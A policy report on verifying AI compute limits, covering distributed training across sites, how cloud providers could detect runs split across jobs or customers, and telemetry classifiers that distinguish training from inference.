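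Quality suffers because each site trains on its own data for a while, so the sites' weights diverge, and the average of several good sets of weights is not necessarily a good set. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for lower traffic and looks for better ways to combine the weights. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight does about as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase did the same, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site to train an equally good model, but this extrapolates very far beyond the experiments.

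The sites can also make each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest changes. They can carry what they leave out over to the next round. The participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each update by a factor of more than 146. Together, these measures cut the traffic to about 1/4,400 of what uncompressed exchanges at every step would have needed.

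Until recently, all the sites still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes this requirement. A central coordinator collects pieces of the weights, combines whatever has arrived in time, and sends the result back. A group of chips that breaks down can rejoin later and catch up. In a simulation of the failures expected among 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional method that also adapts to failures. It needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The groups can also use different generations of chip, and some can take part for only a portion of the run. The registry entries for one parallel run therefore need not start or end at the same time, or name the same hardware.

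Douillard and colleagues found that models of up to 9 billion weights, trained by eight groups, did as well on benchmarks as models trained in the ordinary way. This does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's factor of 1.5, because the benchmarks are fairly coarse. For a model with 5 billion weights, the average scores on text were 69.8 and 70.1, and a modest loss of training efficiency could easily be too small to detect from such close scores. They also report that the comparison becomes more favourable as models grow, but nobody has published a test of this at the scale of a frontier model.

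### The largest runs across separate sites

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 showed that the idea worked with models of up to about 10 billion weights. The largest, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, used up to 112 H100s and about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Its chips spent 18% of their time waiting for exchanges to finish.

In 2025, Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and it scored 24%, no better than guessing.

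Covenant-72B, from March 2026, did much better. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. They trained for 20 minutes, exchanged updates for 70 seconds, and repeated this for the whole run. The chips were therefore busy for 94.5% of the time, though this figure accounts only for waiting and not for any quality lost through averaging. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, while LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. The comparison is not controlled, because the two developers used different data and methods, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judged that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

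Each Covenant site had to hold the entire model, so the memory of the smallest site limited the model's size. The company Macrocosmos, which makes this criticism in *Orion-100B*, avoided the limit by splitting the model across chips, each of which passes its intermediate results to the next. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the company trained a model with 100 billion weights on 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of a centralised run. TAO Daily, which covers the cryptocurrency network behind both projects, calls this the largest run of its kind, which is true by number of weights but probably not by compute. Even at their peak 16-bit speed, 48 A100s would need a year to perform the 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Covenant-72B.

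At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than training the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was within the range Epoch AI had already given for internet runs, so it did not narrow the gap.

The Covenant run shows fairly clearly that such runs stay small mainly because chips are hard to find. Judging by its batch size and the average number of participating sites, it must have taken about 80 days with some 135 chips working at a time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 210 times larger, so finishing it in 80 days with the same efficiency would have required about 28,000 B200s. Communication was a much smaller obstacle, taking up only about 5% of the participants' time.

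### Linked campuses and scattered clusters

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two activities that people call "distributed training". Large companies can link their own data centres to work as one machine, and communities of small contributors can pool their chips over the internet.

AI companies have spread single training runs over several data centres for some time. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its early Gemini models this way, over links fast enough for ordinary data-parallel training with an exchange at every step. Google DeepMind (2026) has since used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Developers usually spread out a run to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical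 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will first enlarge single sites to several gigawatts. There seem to be no public measurements of how much efficiency a frontier run loses when spread over several campuses.

A registry can manage a run across linked campuses because the sites are enormous, one company operates them, and their fibre connections are easy to document. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a provider to detect a run that spans its own data centres, since the provider holds the records for all of them.

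When a training run is split across different providers' clusters, each provider has only its own part of the evidence. Heim and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the shortage of suitable providers. In 2024, they thought it would be very hard even to identify more than ten with enough capacity, and a cheat needs more providers as training runs get bigger. This argument applies to a tenant who has to rent chips, but it is less reassuring about a state, which could have its own clusters.

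### Do small clusters need watching?

A more reassuring view is that frontier training still needs large, visible sites. Epoch AI found that the compute in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a run of only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Frontier companies have little reason to train over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. Epoch AI therefore thinks it unlikely that decentralised projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. On this view, a verifier could begin with the largest data centres and not check the small ones.

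Scher and Thiergart are more worried, because a state breaking an agreement would avoid the few big sites that developers otherwise prefer and train at sites less likely to be noticed. In their example, a state divides 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. The state could easily afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. By one estimate, around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation and recommends that governments set registration thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed. Baker and colleagues also say that a verifier must rule out large, decentralised collections of chips.

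The two sides mostly have different cheaters in mind. Epoch AI mainly doubts that volunteers and small companies can get enough chips. A state that already owns 100,000 chips does not have this problem, so the small size of today's internet runs is weak evidence about what a state could do. But the worried side also has limited evidence. The 30% figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the largest publicly documented runs that trained a model from scratch across scattered sites have used a few hundred chips at most. Nobody outside the big companies has publicly shown that the method works with tens of thousands.

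Whether small clusters matter also depends on the limit. To exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run would need 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. But in 2025, Scher and other colleagues proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and registering every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Covenant-72B reached almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit using chips from anyone who wanted to join, so small clusters already matter under such a rule.

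A limit that starts high may have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP a little over four years from now. To keep controlling models of that capability, governments would have to lower the limit to match, and then either extend the registry to much smaller sites or restrict the connections between chips.

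## Can separate entries be linked back into one run?

A verifier trying to rebuild a split run from registry entries can check who paid for the jobs, when they ran and whether they exchanged data. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, combine all three and argue that cloud providers could detect splitting without reading anyone's code, using information the providers mostly hold already. The paper is an analysis without experiments, so its conclusion depends on its assumptions and on the thresholds a regulator would choose.

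### Five assumptions

Seferis and Fist assume that:

1. fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run;
2. providers can record the main measurements of each job without invading the customer's privacy;
3. providers can establish who their customers are;
4. providers may report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central regulator;
5. developers want to finish a frontier model within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

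The assumption about measurements is the safest, since the method needs only allocation, billing and network records, which providers hold even for bare-metal customers.

The assumption about providers holds for whole runs but is weaker for pieces of runs, because a developer who splits a run can also use providers too small to host all of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is any mix of chips that matches one H100 in performance), and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% comes to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and the 20,000-chip run from the earlier example would occupy less than half a percent of that.

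To identify customers, Seferis and Fist rely on details that providers already collect, many of which are easy to fake if nobody has to check them. They consider sharing reports technically easy but politically hard, since the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Providers could exchange customer identifiers instead of legal names, but they would all need to use the same identifier for the same customer.

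Seferis and Fist aim to make a secret frontier run take three years or more, not to make it impossible. By then, the state of the art should have moved on and regulators should have had time to react. This standard assumes that developers are in a hurry, which is reasonable for a company in a competitive market. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. But if an international agreement held the frontier still, a developer who cheated and took four years would still finish ahead of everyone who had obeyed it.

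### Labelling jobs and adding them up

The method uses one algorithm to label each job and another to add jobs together. The labelling algorithm works as follows:

1. The provider asks the customer what the job is. If the customer says "training", the job gets that label.
2. Otherwise, the provider works out the job's total operations, its throughput (operations per second) and the bandwidth between its servers.
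3. The provider compares each figure with a threshold. If all three reach their thresholds, the label is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training". If none do, it is "non-training".

A customer who trains a model but claims to be serving a chatbot gains nothing by lying, because the provider tests the job regardless of what the customer claims.

The adding algorithm processes one customer's jobs, leaving out those labelled "non-training". For every interval of time, it adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, does the same for parallel jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines the sequential and parallel jobs. It flags the customer for inspection if any of these sums reaches the legal limit, or if any sum divided by the time taken reaches the throughput threshold.

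| Threshold | How Seferis and Fist would set it |
|---|---|
| Total operations of one job | A few orders of magnitude below the legal limit, for example 10²⁴ under a limit of 10²⁶ |
| Total operations of several jobs | At the legal limit |
| Throughput | Low enough that a frontier run would take three to four years |
| Bandwidth between servers | At the speed of the best connections between chips |
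| Data exchanged between parallel jobs | The size of a frontier model times the number of updates in a run, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

Seferis and Fist describe the algorithm's input as jobs that are running or booked for the future. If a run is split into jobs that follow one another, only one job has to exist at any moment, so the provider must also keep records of finished jobs. A workload registry would supply these records.

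The adding algorithm also searches through subsets of a customer's jobs, and 100 jobs have about 10³⁰ subsets. The provider can skip most of this search by adding up all the eligible jobs in a period and comparing the total with the limit, because an extra job never lowers the total.

### Running the hundred jobs through the method

For 10²⁶ operations to take 3.5 years, or about 110 million seconds, the method's throughput threshold must be about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 900 H100s reach that threshold at their peak rate, and about 2,300 reach it at 40% utilisation.

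In the earlier example, each of the 100 consecutive jobs used 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to reach the labelling threshold for total operations, and took 35 hours on 20,000 chips. Making each job slightly smaller to stay below the threshold would not help, because 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, almost nine times the cap. If one customer owns all the jobs, the adding algorithm flags that customer during the first job.

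The algorithm therefore catches this run without adding up its entries. Either the total or the throughput can trigger a flag, and anyone who completes 10²⁶ operations in under 3.5 years must exceed the throughput cap at some point. The total matters only for runs that take 3.5 years or more. A rule based on the total alone would flag far fewer customers, but it would flag this one only on day 145, when the model was finished. The regulator could act earlier if the customer had booked the remaining jobs in advance, but a customer trying to evade the rule has no reason to do so.

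*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* raises the objection that tenants might disguise their training. Seferis and Fist reply, in effect, that disguise can only add activity. Fake internet traffic may make a training job resemble a chatbot, but the job still needs its operations and bandwidth. This is a good reply as far as labels go, because the method flags a 20,000-chip chatbot just as readily as a 20,000-chip training run. The objection still applies at inspection, when someone has to decide which of the flagged jobs were training.

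The reply also depends on the training method staying the same. A developer who switches to parallel groups that seldom communicate does reduce the operations, throughput and bandwidth of each recorded job.

### Who else would be flagged?

Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to miss fewer real violations. They expect the false alarms to be tolerable because only a few companies can afford frontier training. However, a cap of 900 chips applies to many companies that are far from the frontier.

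There seems to be no public count of customers with more than 900 chips, but the world's stock of chips limits how many there can be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.7 million of these, some 1,900 times the 900-chip cap. Everyone else shared the remaining 9.6 million or so in the world's stock, enough for at most 10,600 users with 900 chips each, counting companies that run their own chips as users.

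The real number must be much lower, since some users have far more than 900 chips and many have far fewer. If half of the 9.6 million chips belonged to users above the cap, and those users averaged 5,000 to 20,000 chips each, there would be 240 to 960 flagged users besides the five big developers. Both assumptions are guesses, and the stock of chips has grown since, but a figure in the hundreds still seems more plausible than a few dozen.

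Few of them would be training anything close to the limit. Epoch AI projects only about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and some developers will have made several. Epoch AI also reports that even at OpenAI, about half the compute in 2025 went to inference, and most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

A regulator could visit a few hundred companies, but a flag that shows only that a customer is large would give inspectors little information. It would be more useful to require complete entries from customers that reach the cap, and to inspect only those that could finish a forbidden run within months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days takes 20,000 H100s, so the same 9.6 million chips could supply at most 480 users of that size. Slower runs would get less scrutiny under this approach.

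The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap meant to delay that capability by 3.5 years has to fall at the same rate. After two years, it would be about 100 H100s. Seferis and Fist say that regulators would need to revise the thresholds regularly, but they don't estimate how many more customers each revision would cover.

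### One developer behind many customers

The adding algorithm starts from a customer's identity. If ten customers take turns on the 20,000 chips, running ten jobs each, the throughput cap still flags all ten customers. But an inspector who visits one of them finds only 10²⁵ FLOP of work, and the algorithm's output doesn't link that customer to the other nine.

A cheating developer does better by running the jobs in parallel. Twenty-three customers can rent about 870 chips each, which gives them the 20,000 chips together and keeps each one under the cap even at peak speed. Each customer's share of the run is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the limit, and the algorithm flags none of them. The developer needs 23 convincing customers and a training method that works across 23 groups of chips.

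Identity checks can defeat this if they identify who owns the companies. If the provider knows that all 23 have the same owner, their jobs should be added together. Otherwise, the verifier can link the jobs only by their timing and the data they exchange. Scher and Thiergart, who are concerned with states, would assume that a single actor may be coordinating all of a cloud's customers, in which case knowing the customers' names would not help.

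### How banks deal with split payments

US banking law has dealt with this problem for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Customers could otherwise avoid the report by splitting $12,000 into two deposits of $6,000, so a bank must treat cash transactions on the same business day as one if it knows they are by or for the same person, even if they took place at different branches.

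This does not cover a customer who uses several banks or comes back the next day. Congress therefore made it a crime in 1986 to split transactions to avoid a report, which is known as structuring. The offence applies even if the money was legally obtained and each payment is legal on its own. Banks must also report activity below $10,000 that they find suspicious, including apparent structuring.

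In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 had gone from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. No bank saw enough to file a report, so the adding-up rule did not help, and prosecutors had to rely on the offence of structuring. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting the purchases was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove this later that year.

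An AI rule could copy the offence by making it illegal to divide a run to avoid a per-job limit. The developer with the 100 jobs would break that law even though each job was within the limit. Prosecutors would still have to prove the purpose, which may be harder than with cash. Honest developers save checkpoints and restart their runs all the time, while a shopkeeper seldom has a reason to deposit $9,900 every day. Emails or an engineer's testimony would probably matter more than the registry.

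The cash rule's one-day window would not work for compute, because a training run lasts for months. The cash rule also catches more ordinary payments every year, because inflation makes $10,000 a smaller sum, while a fixed compute limit lets through increasingly capable models as algorithms improve.

There is little evidence on how well the banking rules work, and it is not very encouraging. Banks file about 20 million cash reports a year, but nobody can calculate what share of structuring they catch, because successful structuring leaves no report. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That figure covers every method of laundering, so it is only a rough guide to how well the cash rules work. The rules may also have deterred people who never appear in any statistic.

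The evidence on false alarms is better. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed cases in which the tax authorities had seized money over suspected structuring. The money came from lawful sources in about nine out of ten of the cases it sampled. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Compute regulators would have far fewer customers to watch than banks do, and a cheat would need thousands of chips for months, which is harder to arrange than a series of small deposits. Even so, an unusual pattern of transactions was a poor guide to who was hiding a crime in the seizure cases.

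### Linking jobs by the data they exchange

Parallel jobs that train the same model have to share their updates, whoever is paying. The adding algorithm compares traffic only within one customer's account. If providers also compared it across customers, they could link the 23 customers in the example. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which IP addresses, but expects this to be difficult unless providers share what they see.

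The threshold for data exchange is hard to set. In the earlier example of DeepSeek's V3, one full set of updates at 32 bits per weight is about 2.7 terabytes, and all the exchanges in the run total about 630 petabytes. To set the threshold, Seferis and Fist would reduce this total "by few orders of magnitude for safety reasons". A reduction of three orders of magnitude would put the threshold at 630 terabytes.

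If each site cut the data it sent by a factor of about 4,400, as Covenant-72B did, it would send about 143 terabytes over the whole run and stay well below the threshold. A threshold 10,000 times lower, at 63 terabytes, would catch it. But the sample chatbot from earlier sent 40 terabytes to its users in a month, so a threshold this low would be useful only for data passing between two suspected jobs, not for all data leaving a site.

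As a stricter fallback, Seferis and Fist say a provider can treat any job that looks like training as suspicious if it exchanges data with the outside world, since an ordinary training run should exchange none. This rule worked better before reinforcement learning became common, because the chips that adjust the weights may now exchange data with distant machines throughout a legitimate run, as INTELLECT-2's did.

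They also expect exchanges at regular intervals, which would give investigators a recognisable pattern. INTELLECT-1, for example, exchanged updates about every 38 minutes. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that a developer could lengthen the interval to obscure the pattern. A developer could also use Streaming DiLoCo, a variant that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes. It divides the weights into fragments and sends each one at a different step, which spreads out the traffic and lowers its peaks.

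The groups also do not need to contact each other directly. If they communicate through a coordinator, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, two providers comparing their records would find no traffic between their customers. They would have to notice that both customers were in contact with the same third address. A developer could make that even harder by sending the data through several intermediate servers.

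When a run is split into sequential jobs at different providers, its checkpoint has to move from one provider to the next. For the model with 500 billion weights in the earlier example, about 6 terabytes would leave one site and arrive at another before the next job starts. Seferis and Fist test for data exchange only between parallel jobs, and 6 terabytes is far below either threshold above. Providers could look for matching transfers of this size between the end of one large job and the start of the next. The developer could respond by storing the checkpoint elsewhere for a few days, which would delay the run.

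### Training with almost no communication

Seferis and Fist said their method fails in one case, when parallel training needs almost no communication. They thought this case was unlikely because the experiments available to them used only four servers with eight chips each, and models of up to a billion weights. They argued that at frontier scale, even a 1,000-fold cut in communication would leave enough traffic to detect. They also expected each piece of a split frontier run to be a large job itself.

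Evidence since then has weakened all of these points to some degree. Covenant-72B was at least 72 times larger than the models in those experiments. Each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes of compressed updates every 21 minutes, or some 130 gigabytes a day, which is a tenth of what the sample chatbot sent out. A provider who knew what to look for could still find this traffic, but it would not stand out in a busy data centre.

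The participants' shares of the run were also small. Epoch AI found that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, was running at about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in December 2025, which happens to equal the throughput cap calculated above. That total was spread across many participants, some with only eight chips, so the cap would have flagged few of them, if any.

Covenant's participants exchanged updates thousands of times, so none of this amounts to training with almost no communication. *FlexOlmo* (2025) comes closer. It describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. Different data owners train the experts separately and merge them afterwards.

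Experts trained separately on their own data drifted too far apart to merge well. The method therefore gives every data owner a frozen copy of the same public model. Each owner adds one new expert alongside the frozen model and trains only that expert, so all the new experts learn to work with the same frozen model. The owners can then combine their experts in one model without further training. They exchange nothing during training, so a test for data exchange between parallel jobs would detect nothing. The only transfers are the public model at the start and the finished experts at the end.

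A cheat cannot yet use this method to train a frontier model unnoticed. Someone first has to train the shared model in the usual way, and the owners cannot change its frozen parts. The method seems better suited to adding knowledge to an existing model than to splitting up the main training run, and nobody has publicly shown that it, or anything similar, can replace most of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. But a company that started with a powerful model with public weights could skip training the shared model, which is the hardest part to hide.

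How close the failure case is therefore depends on the compute limit. It may be possible at 10²⁶ FLOP, but nobody has demonstrated it. Training Covenant-72B has already used almost half of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, with traffic that a provider could easily overlook. If training with little communication keeps improving, Seferis and Fist expect that verifiers may need chips that can prove what they ran (hardware attestation).

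## Can measurements of the chips expose a false entry?

A customer who enters a training run as inference can make the label, the project name and the bill agree. But the chips still have to do the training, which affects how much power they draw, how they use their memory and when they send data to each other. Workload classification means inferring a job's type from measurements of the chips. It might catch a false label, but it cannot show that 100 jobs truthfully labelled as training belong to one run.

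### How training differs from inference

Inference needs only the forward pass. Training also needs the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as many operations as inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this difference. Someone hiding training can shift energy use from one moment to another, or do less training, but cannot train on a given number of tokens using only the energy that inference would need.

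This is of limited use to a verifier, because the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed. A chatbot that handles three times as many tokens as the training run needs about as many operations.

The order of the work is more revealing. A training run repeats the same cycle for weeks, and each cycle ends with an update to the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports a brief, deep dip in power when it happens. In a large run, thousands of chips also speed up and slow down together, because they have to exchange their gradients before the next step. Chips answering different users' questions don't have to exchange data with each other.

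Some inference still looks much like training. When a model processes a long prompt, the chips do dense arithmetic at close to full power, and they slow down only when it starts generating the answer. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 deliberately difficult configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. A classifier therefore needs to track how the readings change over time rather than rely on a single snapshot.

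### Signals and doubts

Scher and Thiergart list several measurements that might separate training from inference, but they call the differences speculative.

- **Power draw.** Inference should fluctuate as the chips switch between reading prompts and writing answers. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify jobs this way when the operator is a state trying to hide something.
- **Core utilisation.** This should follow a similar pattern to power. An operator could blur the pattern by training less efficiently, which they suggest might add 20% to the cost.
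- **Numerical precision.** Developers often run finished models with shorter numbers than they used in training. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably fake this too.
- **Traffic between servers.** They have the most confidence in this signal, especially if the verifier also limits the connections between small groups of chips, though better methods of distributed training could get around such limits. The verifier has to measure inside the building, because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, this traffic never leaves the internal network.

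The 20% figure is illustrative, not measured. In the earlier example, it would lengthen a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 chips from 145 days to 174, a delay that a state could easily accept.

### A test with 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier could perform with readings that are already available. Standard monitoring software reports nine figures for Nvidia's chips: how busy the cores and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip through its link to the server. They collected these once a second, which does not noticeably slow the job or reveal any code, data or weights.

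The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models (graphics processors, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes), from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chips were doing.

Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings. It classified 98.2% of 30-second samples correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training and mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training. When fitted to data from eight of the GPU models, it correctly classified more than 99% of the undisguised work on the ninth.

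The 20 families of disguises fall into six classes: manipulating utilisation, reducing memory use, imitating other kinds of work, passing training off as inference, spreading the work over several GPUs, and exploiting knowledge of the classifier. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, measured how well they worked, and then retrained the classifier with examples of them.

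| What the classifier faced | Share it caught |
|---|---|
| Disguises it had learned from | 100% |
| New disguises by an evader who did not know the classifier | 95.2% on average, 59% for the hardest family |
| New disguises spread over several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| New disguises by an evader who knew the classifier, before any retraining against such evaders | 6–100% |
| The same, after retraining on other disguises of this class | 43–87% |

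Retraining the classifier defeated every disguise it was retrained on. But some disguises worked very well when they were new, and in the second round one of them fooled the original classifier every time. The result depends heavily on whether the evader or the verifier adapted last.

The experiments were also much smaller than the runs a registry is meant to catch. No job used more than eight GPUs, all in one server, while the example run uses 20,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on large clusters to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication between chips, but they have not tested this. Their average run lasted less than three minutes, and all the runs together took 65 hours. They did not test chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs, or a service that answers many users at once, which is what an honest chatbot company would be running. They also assumed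 all the readings were genuine.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, and rated them deployable only where the operator cooperates. The June results provide some of that testing for small jobs.

### How many innocent jobs would it flag?

Because most jobs in a data centre are legitimate, even a false-positive rate of 3.06% can make most flags false alarms. If a provider checked 10,000 legitimate jobs and the rate applied to each job, the classifier would flag about 306 of them. If the provider also checked ten disguised training runs and the classifier flagged all ten, only about one flag in 32 would be a real violation.

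Rahman and Tajdari report that 97% of the runs the classifier labelled "training" were training runs, but this figure would not apply to a data centre. Training made up 62% of the runs in their experiments, so most of the runs labelled "training" were bound to be correct.

The 3.06% also seems to apply to each 30-second window of readings, not to each job. An hour-long job has 120 such windows, and at this rate the classifier would flag three or four by mistake. A provider that questioned customers after every flagged window would question nearly everyone.

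A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated flags. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one that raises an alarm only when it flags three out of five successive time windows. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is a good result for the single chip he measured, but at the same rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Judging a job by all its chips together would make more sense, since a large training run needs thousands of chips training at once. Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for this approach on a real cluster.

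Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives the probability that a job is training, so its users can also choose how high that probability must be before they act. A cloud company could require near certainty before troubling a customer, while a regulator looking for a secret training run could accept more false alarms.

### Readings that the operator can forge

When a tenant rents a virtual machine, the provider can collect the chips' readings through software that the tenant does not control. This protection is lost on bare metal or when the operator itself is the suspect. An operator controls the software that reports the readings, so it could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier would not help then, because the data it receives would not reflect what the chips are doing.

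In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding proposal for a follow-up project, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in Nvidia's software and the operating system could let an evader insert false readings.

Rahman and Tajdari say a trustworthy system would need three things. The monitor must get its readings from a part of the chip that the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a secret key built into the hardware, and include a fresh random number from the verifier in each signature so that the operator cannot reuse old readings. The hardware must also check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

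Signed telemetry would prove that a reading came from a particular chip and that nobody changed it on the way, but the classifier could still misjudge a genuine reading. Rival states would also have to agree on whose keys to trust. China might suspect that an American chip designer could sign false readings, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese laboratory had extracted the keys from chips it holds.

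Ansari considers the counters in existing chips the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging. Purpose-built meters on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread. Like nuclear inspectors, Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering instead of requiring hardware that nobody can tamper with. This standard is more realistic, but inspectors would have to return to check for signs of tampering.

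Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the assumption that the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. Instead of asking the chip for readings, the verifier sends it a task and times the answer. They designed four kinds of task:

- a search for a number that satisfies a condition, which takes many attempts in parallel;
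- large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI models;
- long calculations in which each step depends on the one before;
- calculations on data that must stay in the chip's own memory.

If another job is using the chip or has pushed the verifier's data out of memory, the answer arrives late. On an older Nvidia chip, the T4, Monfared and colleagues found that a language model running alongside the search task delayed the answers, and that a larger model delayed them more.

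These delays show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training. They could therefore expose a false "idle" entry but not a false "inference" entry, which is more useful to an operator hiding training. An operator could also have a spare chip of the same model respond to the queries. Monfared and colleagues accept this possibility, but it would matter a great deal in a registry that has to account for every chip. They present their measurements as indications of use, not proof.

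### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by using its own instruments. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this with a smart plug on a desktop computer. In 49 test jobs, the plug's readings broadly agreed with the chip's own power readings. The plug also captured power used outside the GPU, which the chip's readings do not cover. That power rose from around 70–80 watts in undisguised AI jobs to 180–230 watts under some disguises, which made the computer's main processor work hard.

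Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, a newer chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tested four disguises, each time training the classifier on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the power dip during a weight update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. But they wrote that rule specifically for this disguise, so the improved rate is weaker evidence of how well the method would catch disguises nobody has thought of yet.

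These sensors create a privacy problem, because other researchers have used electrical and magnetic emissions to recover the structure of AI models and even their weights. A rival state would not want a foreign sensor next to its best model. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a sensor taking 38,000 samples a second was about 95% accurate, nearly as good as one taking almost 10 million. Using the slowest sensor that is accurate enough might make monitoring easier to accept, although they did not test how much less it would reveal.

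A single meter for a whole building would be less intrusive still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power draw and looked for the shared rhythm of chips that train in step. With two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method depends on rapid changes in the load, so an electricity bill would not be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, much like other industrial users, so the size of the load does not identify it. The method still needs to be tested on a real data centre.

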